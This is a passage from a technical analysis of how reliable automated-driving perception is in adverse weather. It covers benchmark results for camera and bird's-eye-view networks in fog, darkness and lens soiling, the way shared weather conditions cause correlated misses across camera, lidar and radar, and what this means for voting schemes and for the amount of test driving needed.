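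These gains give a rough idea of how much lost information matters, and suggest that it matters most at night. They may overstate its effect, because the annotators had instructions to be cautious, and a network can use faint differences in brightness that people don't notice on a screen.

The third test compares the camera with a sensor that still detects the object. For water on the lens, the best comparison is a clean camera next to the wet one. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers dripped water on one lens and kept the other dry. *SoilingNet* (2019) argues that dripping water may not reproduce the effect of real raindrops, which splash hard against the lens. In fog or darkness, the camera can be compared with a radar or lidar that still receives an echo. The echo confirms that the object was in the line of sight, but somebody still has to check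 whether it is recognisable in the image.

### Scores under synthetic weather

Most camera benchmarks use software to degrade clear images, which lets researchers choose the severity and reuse the labels. The most extensive for driving is RoboBEV, which Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. It tests bird's-eye-view networks, which merge the images from the six cameras around a car into one map seen from above and mark objects on it with three-dimensional boxes. Because all six cameras feed one network, they form a single channel.

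Xie and colleagues applied eight kinds of corruption, at three severities, to the validation images of nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. They tested 30 camera-only models on these images without retraining the models. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. The table shows the share of its clear-image score that each of four models kept, averaged over the severities.

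| Model | Clear score | Fog | Darkness | Motion blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 93% | 66% | 63% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.52 | 79% | 49% | 52% | 36% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.54 | 83% | 49% | 68% | 26% |
| BEVerse (tiny) | 0.47 | 60% | 13% | 57% | 14% |

All 30 models performed worse on corrupted images. Models that scored higher on clear images also tended to score higher on corrupted ones, but they did not keep a larger share of their clear-image score. Models that explicitly estimate each pixel's distance generally lost more, and their distance estimates were worst in snow and darkness.

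Xie and colleagues chose severities that would not destroy performance, so their fog leaves most of the information in the image. The small losses in fog therefore do not show that fog is harmless. The benchmark tests how networks handle unfamiliar images more than how they handle lost information.

One of their retraining experiments shows the difference clearly. They trained BEVFormer on corrupted images and tested it again. Retraining recovered 59 percent of the loss in snow, 54 percent in motion blur, 42 percent in darkness and 28 percent in fog. When the corruption consisted of dropping two, four or five of the six cameras, retraining recovered only 6 percent, since nothing in the remaining images replaces most of the missing view. (The same software produced the training and test corruptions, which favours the retrained model.)

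A more recent study, *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (Chung, An and colleagues, 2026), tested two sizes of a fast network called Fast-BEV on nuScenes. It used stronger corruption and applied it to all six cameras at once.

| Average precision | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Mild fog | 23.4% | 29.0% |
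| Heavy fog | 17.3% | 23.1% |
| Mild blur | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| Medium blur | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Strong blur | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Strong pixel noise | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 20% of the view covered | 18.0% | 23.0% |

The larger network is about 5 points better on clear images but only 0.3 points better in strong blur. The gap would shrink like this if the blur had removed most of the information, although unfamiliarity with blur could have the same effect.

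Chung and colleagues also tried to gain robustness by combining varied copies of the smaller network. They retrained three copies at different learning rates and averaged their weights, which raised the score in heavy fog from 17.3 to 17.5 percent. When they first made the copies more different by deleting random sets of unimportant connections, the score rose to 19.2 percent. In strong noise, even this method reached only 1.8 percent. Averaging produces a single network, so the experiment provides little evidence about two separate channels with a vote. It does show how little the copies could add to each other when all six images were bad.

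*RESBev* (2026) reports better robustness for several bird's-eye-view networks, including under corruptions it was not trained on. Because methods continue to improve, an assessor should rerun these tests on the actual network rather than rely on a published percentage.

### Dirt, water and ice on the lens

Lens dirt has its own datasets because road cameras rarely record it in a controlled way. The best known is part of *WoodScape* (2019), which has images from the exposed fisheye cameras around a car. The dataset separates opaque dirt, such as mud and dust, from transparent layers, such as water and ice, but *WoodScape* notes that water often makes opaque patches too.

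WoodScape's soiling images are used mainly to train software that finds dirt, and they don't directly measure how many road users a network misses because of it. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that some labels were imprecise and that information from the test images had leaked into the training set. Leakage inflates scores, so they built a smaller, corrected subset.

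In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion for 3D Object Detection*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on object detection by blurring areas of nuScenes images in the shape of dirt patches from WoodScape. The average precision of a camera-only network fell from 35.6 to 20.9 percent. The researchers did not retrain the network on blurred images, so the fall reflects both the lost information and the network's unfamiliarity with such images. Because they blurred the patches rather than blacking them out, the result is more relevant to water or condensation than to thick mud.

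In the 2020 study of camera failures, most detectors tolerated most of the dirt and scratches, but ice and condensation severely affected all of them. A test plan that includes only specks of mud will therefore miss the worst cases.

### Synthetic and real weather

Synthetic images allow an exact comparison, because the scene and labels stay the same and only the weather changes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes versions of Cityscapes that add a layer of fog or rain to clear images. The layer leaves out some effects of real weather, such as reflections on a wet road or dirty water on the windscreen.

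A network trained on synthetic fog scored 45.6 percent on ACDC's images of real fog, slightly less than the 46.4 percent scored by RefineNet trained only on clear images. After training on ACDC's real images, RefineNet scored 65.7 percent in fog.

Xie and colleagues found that training with synthetic corruption helped a little. They trained a detector called FCOS3D only on daytime nuScenes images, and it scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruption to its training raised the night score to 0.125. They describe this as a 45.8 percent improvement, but it recovers only 13 percent of the drop from day to night. In a similar test with real rain, training with synthetic corruption recovered about 15 percent of the drop.

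Synthetic tests are useful for finding the severity at which a network begins to fail and for comparing two versions of it, but they are weak evidence of how often it will fail on the road.

Real datasets also lack some combinations of conditions. Each of ACDC's adverse recordings contains only one condition, so the dataset has no foggy or rainy nights. *BTSeg* (2023) used a test set called ACG that includes combinations such as rain at night, but it has only 922 images. Real images are scarcest for rare combinations, which may be the most dangerous.

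### What training and restoration can repair

Training on real adverse images is the most effective way to reduce errors caused by unfamiliar conditions, and it need not make the network worse in clear weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 percent on ACDC, about the same as or better than networks trained on only one of the two. A single HRNet trained on all four ACDC conditions scored 75.0 percent on ACDC, while four specialist networks, each used in its own condition, scored 70.9 percent.

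A retrained model can score well on average and still be dangerously weak on one class. DeepLabv3+ models, each retrained for a single condition, scored 68.7 percent overall in fog and 59.2 percent at night, but for the class "person" the fog model scored only 53.5 percent and the night model 67.4 percent. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that the fog score is low because distant people are already small in the image and fog also takes away their contrast.

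Image restoration instead uses one network to remove haze, brighten the picture or sharpen it, then passes the result to an ordinary detector. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) compared several combinations of a dehazing network with the detector YOLOv10. Dehazing raised average precision from 50.5 percent to between 77.9 and 80.5 percent on synthetic haze, but only from 42.6 to between 45.5 and 46.6 percent on real haze. The gain was probably larger on synthetic haze because it follows a formula that a network can learn to reverse.

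Restoration may work better when it accounts for how thick the fog is. *ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) classifies fog as light, medium or heavy, then chooses one of three dehazing networks. It reports gains of up to 13 points in average precision in tests on Cityscapes and real haze. But *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) concludes from earlier work that restoring images before detection generally performs worse than training the detector directly on bad-weather images, largely because restoration can alter features the detector needs.

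Restoration can't bring back lost information. If the image is the same with and without the truck, the restored image will be too. The restoration network may also fill the white area with plausible road, which can make the image look better to a person or score higher on an image-quality monitor. Restoration is most useful when engineers can't retrain the detector. They should avoid putting one restoration network in front of two detectors, because its mistakes would reach both.

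### Counting the misses that networks share

The benchmarks by Xie, Chung, Sakaridis and their colleagues score each model in each condition, but they do not measure how often two models miss the same object in the same frame.

Older work on image classification suggests that networks will share many errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different networks made errors on the same images more consistently than different people did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks of the same design trained on very different images shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Training redundant networks on different data may therefore reduce shared errors more than giving them different architectures.

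Even so, diversity has limits. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, varied the training data, architecture and starting values of networks that classified small pictures. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.60. In the earlier example of two channels that each miss 1 truck in 1,000, the same correlation would mean about 600 joint misses in a million, instead of the one expected if the misses were independent. This is only an illustration, since small pictures are very different from road scenes.

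To measure how often an actual pair of networks fails together, an engineer has to count the road users that both miss. In this invented example, networks A and B process the same 10,000 labelled road users, 9,000 in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. The last column shows the number of shared misses predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

| Condition | Both detect | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both miss | Predicted by multiplying |
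|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,658 | 162 | 162 | 18 | 4 |
| Fog | 520 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| All | 9,178 | 242 | 242 | 338 | 34 |

Networks A and B each miss 5.8 percent of all the objects. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to share 34, but they share 338, of which 320 are in fog. B misses 10 percent of the objects that A misses in clear weather and 80 percent of those that A misses in fog.

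If each network misses 40 percent of 1,000 objects in fog, the networks could share anywhere from 0 to 400 misses, and published averages would not show how many.

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) uses error consistency, a measure of overlap in errors that corrects for the overlap expected by chance. It is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical errors. In the invented example, it is about 0.08 in clear weather and 0.67 in fog.

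Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two scores for a group of detectors. Coverage falls as errors made by all the detectors become more common, and certainty falls as errors made by at least one become more common. No voting rule can score above the coverage or below the certainty. If false objects are ignored and all objects in fog count equally, A and B have a coverage of 68 percent and a certainty of 52 percent, so no vote between them can find more than 68 percent of the road users in fog.

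*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a camera network and a lidar network missed the same objects in nuScenes. Of 187,544 objects, both networks found 37.8 percent, only the camera network found 8.6 percent, only the lidar network found 22.4 percent, and neither found 31.2 percent. If the networks missed objects independently, multiplying their miss rates would give the share missed by both. That product is 21.3 percent, and the actual share is nearly 1.5 times as high.

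Distance explains part of the excess, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. But an excess remains when the objects are split by distance. Within 10 metres, both networks missed the same 5.2 percent of objects, while multiplying their separate miss rates gives 2.9 percent. Beyond 50 metres, the shared miss rate was 58.3 percent, compared with 47.9 percent from multiplication.

Cao and colleagues left out weather and lighting because these vary by scene, and a scene-wide label can't explain why a camera detects one pedestrian in a rainy frame and misses another. But scene labels are enough to count shared misses separately for fog, night and rain.

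The report should also state how many different objects the count includes. In video, the 320 shared misses in fog could come from eight vehicles that each appear in 40 frames, which would be much weaker evidence than misses of 320 separate vehicles. Both networks need fixed confidence thresholds and the same rule for matching boxes to objects, because these choices affect the count.

Finally, annotators should look at the images behind the shared misses. Suppose they can find 120 of the 320 objects from the foggy images alone, but need another sensor or a clear image to locate the other 200. Better training may recover many of the 120. Another camera network is unlikely to help with most of the 200, so the vehicle must either use a sensor that fog affects less or drive more slowly.

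## Calculating joint failure when the weather is shared

Counting shared misses in fog gives the joint miss rate for fog alone. An assessor usually wants the rate for all driving, which also depends on how common fog is and takes one line to calculate.

### The sum over conditions

Let w be a condition such as clear weather, rain or fog, and let P(w) be the share of a vehicle's encounters with other road users that happen in it. In that condition, the camera channel misses a road user with probability a(w) and the lidar channel with probability b(w). Each encounter belongs to exactly one condition, so

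P(both miss) = sum over w of P(w) × P(both miss, given w).

This is true of any two channels. To go further, an engineer needs conditional independence, the assumption that channels fail independently once the weather and lighting are fixed. If it holds, a miss by the camera in fog carries no further information about the lidar, and the last factor is a(w) × b(w):

P(both miss) = sum over w of P(w) × a(w) × b(w).

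The tempting shortcut is to average each channel's miss rate over all weather and multiply the averages, A and B. The shortcut is wrong by

P(both miss) - A × B = sum over w of P(w) × (a(w) - A) × (b(w) - B).

The right-hand side is a covariance. A condition increases it if both channels do worse than their averages in that condition, or if both do better. Fog that is bad for both channels and clear weather that is good for both therefore push the joint failure rate above the product of their individual rates, even if the channels share no hardware, code or training data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for redundant and independent sensing subsystems. The benefit of such subsystems depends on this covariance.

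The covariance can also be negative. Suppose two conditions are equally common, the camera misses 1 percent of road users in one and 0.01 percent in the other, and a second channel has the same rates reversed. Multiplying the averages gives 25.5 joint misses per million encounters, but summing over the conditions gives only 1. Littlewood and Miller's model of programs written by different methods uses the same mathematics. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies that model to neural networks and concludes that failures will be negatively correlated if different inputs are difficult for different methods. This is too strong, since two channels can have quite different miss rates and still both be at their worst in fog.

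### A worked case with camera, lidar and radar

The miss rates and weather shares in this table are invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, per million encounters in all weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Rain | 8% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Dense fog | 2% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 |
| All | 100% | 0.00217 | 0.00125 | 100.2 |

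Both channels miss the same road user in about 1.0 in 10,000 encounters. This is 37 times the rate of 2.7 in a million obtained by multiplying the averages in the bottom row. Fog accounts for 2 percent of encounters but 99.8 percent of joint misses. Halving the camera's miss rate in fog would therefore almost halve the joint rate, while halving it in clear weather would barely change the joint rate.

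The correlation coefficient of the misses is only about 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the channels always miss together. Even a correlation this small matters a great deal when failures are rare. The lidar misses 0.125 percent of road users on average, but it misses 4.6 percent of those the camera has missed, because 92 percent of the camera's misses happen in fog.

Adding a radar that misses 0.001 of road users in clear weather, 0.002 in rain and 0.005 in fog reduces the rate at which all three channels miss the same road user to about 5 in 10 million. This is a 200-fold improvement over the other two channels alone, but still about 160 times the rate that multiplying the three averages gives. The radar's average miss rate of 0.00116 would suggest an 860-fold improvement, but that average comes mostly from clear weather. The other two channels fail together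 mostly in fog, where the radar misses 1 in 200.

The improvement also depends on how the car uses the radar. The figure of 5 in 10 million assumes that any one channel can trigger braking. Under a two-out-of-three vote, the system misses a road user whenever at least two channels miss them, which happens at a rate of 115 per million. That is slightly worse than the rate for the camera and lidar alone when either can trigger braking. The vote protects against phantom braking, but in this example it removes all of the radar's benefit in fog.

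### Why correlation remains inside the fog class

Conditional independence requires a fixed condition, but "dense fog" covers a range of thicknesses. Suppose the fog is relatively thin in four fifths of the fog encounters, where the camera misses 1 percent of road users and the lidar 0.5 percent. In the thickest fifth, they miss 46 and 23 percent. The averages in fog are still 10 and 5 percent, as in the table. But the share of road users in fog missed by both channels at once rises from 0.5 to 2.1 percent, and the joint rate for all driving rises from 100 to 424 per million.

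The covariance formula explains the increase, because thick fog is worse than average fog for both channels. An engineer who knows only the two averages can't rule out an even higher rate. The channels can't both miss more than the 5 percent that the lidar misses, so the upper limit is about 1,000 per million, ten times the result in the table.

Splitting fog into more classes helps, but each class still covers a range of densities and has less data. The distance to the object also matters, because both signals fade with every metre of fog. It therefore makes sense to sort encounters by the product of the extinction coefficient and the distance, as well as by weather label.

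Some variation will remain because nobody records every influence. *Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse umfelderfassender Sensorik* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2016), a German paper on sensor reliability, proposes a model for one sensor that allows for this. The model treats the sensor's accuracy as a function of varying, recorded conditions such as rain intensity. It also divides the data into short blocks of time and gives each block a random effect to account for unrecorded influences. Within a block, the measurements should then be roughly independent.

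The team tested the model on a lidar in a parked car, facing a wooden wall 38 metres away. They heated the sensor's housing and divided about 25 minutes of data into 30-second blocks. Heating increased the spread of the position errors by 46 percent on average. In most blocks, unrecorded influences still multiplied the spread by a factor between 0.66 and 1.52, although neither the car nor the wall moved and no rain fell. An engineer who wanted to use such a model for joint failures would have to extend it so that the random effects of two channels can rise and fall together.

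Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether sorting inputs by difficulty makes networks' errors independent. They sorted small pictures into eight groups by how uncertain two networks were about them. Even in the most uncertain group, the errors had correlations of 0.23 to 0.45, and in the groups where the networks were most confident, the correlations were close to 1. Road scenes may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume conditional independence just because the data have difficulty labels.

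A sum over weather conditions leaves out shared causes unrelated to the weather, such as software and calibration faults. Possenti and colleagues accept independence as a reasonable approximation when direct sun blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. They argue that the approximation can fail for software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, and for calibration faults, which shift the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally.

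The safest remedy is to replace a(w) × b(w) with a measured joint miss rate wherever the data allow it. Joint misses are common enough to count in fog, which matters most in the worked case. In clear weather they are too rare to count, so the engineer has to multiply the two rates and defend the assumption that misses are independent in that weather.

### What correlation does to a three-sensor vote

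In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) at Audi and the Technical University of Munich calculated how much extra test driving correlated sensor errors can require. Their hypothetical system combines three identical lidars or radars by majority vote. Each sensor takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds and makes one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours (10^-7 per hour). The system fails when at least two of the three sensors err in the same measurement.

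In a single measurement, each of the three sensors errs with probability p = 1.4 × 10^-12. If the errors are independent, the probability that two sensors err together is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. At 72,000 measurements per hour, that makes 4.2 × 10^-19 failures per hour, or one in roughly 270 trillion years. Nothing in a car is that reliable, so an assessor who gets this result should doubt that the errors are independent.

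For rare errors, the correlation coefficient is almost the same as the probability that one sensor errs when another has erred. Suppose it is 10^-5, so that when one sensor errs, a given second sensor also errs one time in 100,000. The three pairs then give 3 × 10^-5 × 10^-7, or about 3 × 10^-12 failures per hour. This rate is still very low, but it is about 7 million times what it would be if the sensors erred independently.

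The team also asked how much driving would show that the whole system fails less than once in 10 million hours. If a sensor drives t hours without an error, their method gives a 95 percent probability that its error rate is below 1.92/t. The constant depends on what the engineer assumes before the test, and a conventional significance test uses 3.0 instead. When the sensors' errors are more correlated, each sensor has to be more reliable, and showing that takes a longer test.

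| Correlation between errors | Each sensor may err once in | Error-free driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 3,100 hours | 5,900 hours |
| 0.06 | 1.7 million hours | 3.2 million hours |
| 1 | 10 million hours | 19.2 million hours |

The row for 0.06 applies the team's formula to the correlation between camera and lidar in the worked case. At that correlation, testing the vote still requires a sixth of the driving needed to test a single sensor. The engineer also has to fix the length of the test in advance, because extending it until the results improve would bias them. If one error occurs in 19.2 million hours, the 95 percent limit doubles to two errors in 10 million hours.

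The 40 hours are therefore of little use without proof that the correlation is tiny. Berk and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that proving it will probably take more driving than testing the sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much test data is needed for two channels. At a correlation of 0.01, the amount falls only about 100-fold, and showing that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

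The formula for the larger correlations is the beta-binomial distribution. In this model, all three sensors share an error probability that varies randomly between measurements, and they err independently given that probability. The random variation represents the weather, so the formula is closely related to the sum over conditions, but with a continuous range of severities instead of three classes.

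The smooth curve of severities limits what the model can represent. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German overview of the project, notes that the model cannot explicitly represent some extreme kinds of dependence. Slush across the whole front of a car is a plausible example. With a correlation of 0.01, the model implies that when one sensor errs, the other two also err about 2 times in 10,000. If every shared error came from slush that blinds all three sensors, the correlation could still be 0.01, but the other two would err 100 times in 10,000. An engineer who has measured only pairs of sensors can't distinguish the two cases.

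The 2017 model has other limits. It assumes identical sensors that measure the same things. It combines missed objects, phantom objects and wrong positions into one error rate, and leaves the choice of weather conditions to experts. It replaces real fusion software with a vote. The team calls its results conservative because modern fusion would probably do better, but that doesn't account for errors the fusion software adds.

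The 2018 overview applies the method to a stricter target of one failure in a billion hours. Testing the complete system against this target would take about 2 billion hours. With three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, the system can meet the target even if each sensor errs about 1.5 times in 1,000 hours, and on the order of 1,000 hours of testing would be enough. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that independence is questionable, but argue that cameras, lidars and radars should depend on each other only weakly because they measure in different ways.

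They give no measurements to support this, and the available ones are less encouraging. The counts that Cao and colleagues published for a camera network and a lidar network on nuScenes imply a correlation of about 0.40. Those counts include many small, distant objects in single frames, so the correlation may be lower for errors that endanger people, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude lower to justify 1,000 hours. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* that a feasible amount of testing could potentially validate an automated vehicle, but that possibility depends on a correlation far below 0.40.

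The calculation also assumes that all three sensors are working. The 2018 overview suggests adjusting it if, say, darkness or dirt leaves only two sensors for 20 percent of the time. If the car still needs two detections before it brakes, the system fails when either remaining sensor misses. At 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours for each sensor, that happens about 6 times in 10,000 hours of total driving, which is 600,000 times the target. The overview's alternatives are cleaning the sensor, lighting the scene for it, or restricting when the automated system may drive.

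### How much to test in each kind of weather

Berk and colleagues divide the test time in proportion to the weather. Their invented region is sunny 65 percent of the time, rainy 15 percent, cloudy 15 percent and snowy 5 percent, so the cars drive 12.48 million of the 19.2 million test hours in sun, 2.88 million each in rain and under cloud, and 0.96 million in snow. The overall error rate needs no correction because each kind of weather makes up the same share of the test as it does of driving on the road. But their weather categories leave out fog, which causes nearly all the joint failures in the worked case.

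Engineers can instead test rare conditions more often than they occur in real driving and correct for this afterwards. For each condition, they divide the number of joint misses by the number of encounters, then multiply this measured rate by the condition's share of real driving. They add the products across all conditions to estimate the overall joint miss rate.

The table shows three ways to divide 100,000 test encounters between the conditions of the worked case. The last column gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the contribution from clear weather if no joint misses occur there during the test.

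| Encounters in clear / rain / fog | Expected joint misses in fog | Standard error of the fog rate | Clear-weather contribution not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 / 8,000 / 2,000 (proportional) | 10 | 32% | 30 per million |
| 70,000 / 10,000 / 20,000 | 100 | 10% | 39 per million |
| 25,000 / 25,000 / 50,000 | 250 | 6% | 108 per million |

The middle plan measures the fog rate about three times as precisely as the proportional one, with little loss of certainty about clear weather. The last plan yields too little clear-weather data to rule out that clear weather contributes as many joint misses as fog, because even a very low rate matters when it applies to 90 percent of driving. An engineer who forgets to reweight the last plan's results would also report a joint miss rate 25 times too high.

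Reweighting makes it easier to adapt the estimate to a new region. Berk and colleagues point out that the mix of weather varies from place to place. If fog accounts for 4 percent of encounters instead of 2, the engineer only has to change the weights, and the joint rate in the worked case doubles. The weights should come from encounters with road users, not from hours of weather at the nearest airport, because people may drive less in fog.

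Conditions within each class also have to be weighted correctly. If a team does all its fog tests at a visibility of 50 metres, no weight for "fog" can turn the result into a rate for fog of every density. The standard errors in the table assume independent encounters. If 2,000 fog encounters come from four mornings, the fog density on those mornings may determine the result, so the test should cover many separate days.

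Successive measurements depend on each other too, like video frames of the same vehicle. Berk and colleagues therefore count each run of at least a chosen number of consecutive errors as one event. This also suits driver-assistance software, which usually ignores an error that lasts for only one measurement.

Engineers can collect extra data on rare weather at proving grounds, where they can control some of the conditions. According to the 2018 overview, combining the results with the frequency of each condition takes less testing than driving on public roads, and the tests are partly repeatable. But the team has to know and measure the important influences in advance, and can examine only some of their interactions. Such a plan can easily leave out a combination like rain at night with a dirty windscreen.

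### Estimating error rates without knowing what was there

Finding objects that a sensor missed normally requires a reference truth, a trusted record of what was on the road. Producing this record takes better sensors, human labelling or both. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether comparing redundant sensors with each other could replace it. If so, cars with ordinary sensors and human drivers could supply the data.

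The method records whether each sensor reports an object in one area around the car. Three sensors can give eight patterns of yes and no. Because the shares of the eight patterns add up to 100 percent, the data provide seven separate numbers. If the sensors err independently, there are also seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Software can therefore look for the values that best explain the patterns. For example, if two sensors often report an object when the third does not, the third probably misses many objects.

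Any dependence between the sensors adds unknowns, so the engineer needs more sensors or further assumptions. Splitting the data by weather doesn't help with three sensors, because each kind of weather adds seven numbers and seven unknowns. Berk and colleagues included dependence in their model and recovered the correct error rates from synthetic data, provided the model described the dependence adequately. They say the main challenge is checking whether it does without a reference truth.

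Errors that all the sensors share are the hardest to detect from their data. Suppose a car records 10,000 moments, with a truck ahead in 1,000 of them. In 50 of those, slush covers all three sensors and none reports the truck. In the other 950, each sensor independently misses the truck 2 percent of the time, and there are no false alarms. The data look exactly as they would if a truck had been ahead in only 950 moments and there had been no slush.

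A method that assumes independence will therefore classify the 50 moments as empty road. It will estimate that each sensor misses 2 percent of trucks, when the true rate is 6.9 percent. It will also estimate that all three sensors miss 8 trucks in a million, when they actually miss 5 percent, more than 6,000 times as many. More data of the same kind would make these estimates look more precise without correcting them. A model that allows for dependence between sensors may infer some of the hidden misses from cases in which two of the three fail, but slush that always covers all three produces no such cases.

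Tests on real data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach in an area covered by five sensors and compared its estimates with a reference from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to data from Waymo, a robotaxi company. The estimates were close, but the method was not robust to changes in its parameters.

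An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude can help find a sensor that has become much worse than the rest of the fleet, but it is too rough to prove a low joint failure rate. Even a reference truth may not reveal shared errors if it comes from lidar, because fog that hides a truck from the car's lidar may also hide it from the reference lidar.

To find shared misses, engineers need evidence that doesn't come through the same fog or slush. If every sensor tracks a truck, loses it for three seconds and then finds it again, the truck was probably there all along. If a human driver brakes hard while all the sensors report an empty road, the driver may have seen something they missed. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete because a truck that no sensor ever detects leaves no track, and the driver may not see it either. But each gives annotators a short list of moments to check by hand.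 They can start with the moments in fog, where the sum over conditions predicts most of the joint misses.

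## Choosing sensors that fail under different conditions

Fog caused nearly all the joint misses in the worked case, so an engineer should choose sensors based on the worst rows of the tracing table. In each condition in the operational design domain, at least one sensor must still supply the information the driving task needs. If the car brakes only when two channels agree, two sensors must supply it.

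The car needs to detect objects in its path and measure their distance and speed. Often it also needs to identify them, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a litter bin, may step into the road. Any one sensor can supply only some of this information.

The sensor range a car needs depends on its speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a damp road needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 91 metres from 100 km/h. A sensor with a range of 20 metres in fog is therefore good enough up to about 43 km/h. Listing that speed in the table is more useful than writing "works" or "fails", because the designer can then choose between adding a sensor and slowing the car down.

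### Camera with lidar

Much of the evidence on this pair comes from one set of recordings, which Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) described in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. In February and December 2019 they drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with cameras, lidars, a radar and two kinds of infrared camera. Only about 10,000 of the 1.4 million frames were recorded in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres), so the team also recorded in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. Their pulsed lidars reach 100 metres or more in clear air, but fog or snow could cut that to less than 20 metres.

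The pair works well at night because the lidar makes up for most of what the camera loses in the dark. *SAMFusion* (2025) compares detectors on these recordings, using three-dimensional boxes. For pedestrians 30 to 50 metres away, average precision fell from 14.5 percent by day to 6.4 percent at night for a camera-only detector, from 51.8 to 48.1 percent for a lidar-only detector, and from 66.6 to 61.1 percent for DeepInteraction, a network that uses both sensors. The camera-only scores are low even by day, mainly because a single camera has to estimate distance.

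Fog can make detection worse even when a network combines camera and lidar data. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, DeepInteraction scored 28.6 percent over all the daytime recordings but 10.6 percent in fog, and MVXNet fell from 29.8 to 16.7 percent. The scores of two other networks barely changed, but both were already much lower at that distance.

A newer lidar may still fail in fog. For *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked cars 10 to 20 metres from a photon-counting lidar and blew artificial fog in between. In their hardest condition, the cars' echoes had less than 40 percent of their clear-air strength. The true echo was among the two strongest in only 25.5 percent of the beams that should have hit a car, and among the three strongest in 34.9 percent. Typical lidars report only two or three echoes per beam, so in such fog they would discard most of the cars' echoes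 before any neural network received the data.

Fog does not have to be extreme to weaken echoes this much. Uniform fog with a visibility of about 100 metres would reduce an echo from 15 metres away to 40 percent of its strength in clear air. The comparison is rough because the team's fog was patchy. If a lidar passed on the whole received signal, software would at least have a chance of finding the weaker echoes.

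Lidars that measure a shift in frequency compare the returning light with a copy of their own beam, which helps them reject sunlight and the beams of other lidars. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with sensors from the lidar maker Aeva, includes a scene in which severe glare spoils the camera image but the lidar still measures range accurately, which is consistent with this ability to reject sunlight. It also describes the degradation in fog as minimal, but an example is not enough to support that claim, because no processing can recover light that the droplets have scattered away. Assessors should rate this kind of lidar the same as any other in fog until someone has measured its range at a known visibility.

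### What radar adds, and what it leaves out

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested the three main sensors side by side in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt. A white Audi drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h. The team repeated this in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres per hour, and in fog with about 8 metres of visibility, each in light and darkness.

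The radar received plenty of echoes from the car in every condition, with the fewest in heavy rain. It also picked up the rain, out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. The lidar's returns from the ground fell from about 14,000 to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. In daytime fog, the camera detector's confidence was close to its dry-air level only when the car was near. At night the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The night test was harsher than most real driving because the only lights in the hall were those of the approaching car.

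This is good evidence that radar detects a moving car through fog in which the other two sensors fail, but it provides little evidence about how well radar detects a pedestrian, a stopped truck or any object more than 20 metres away.

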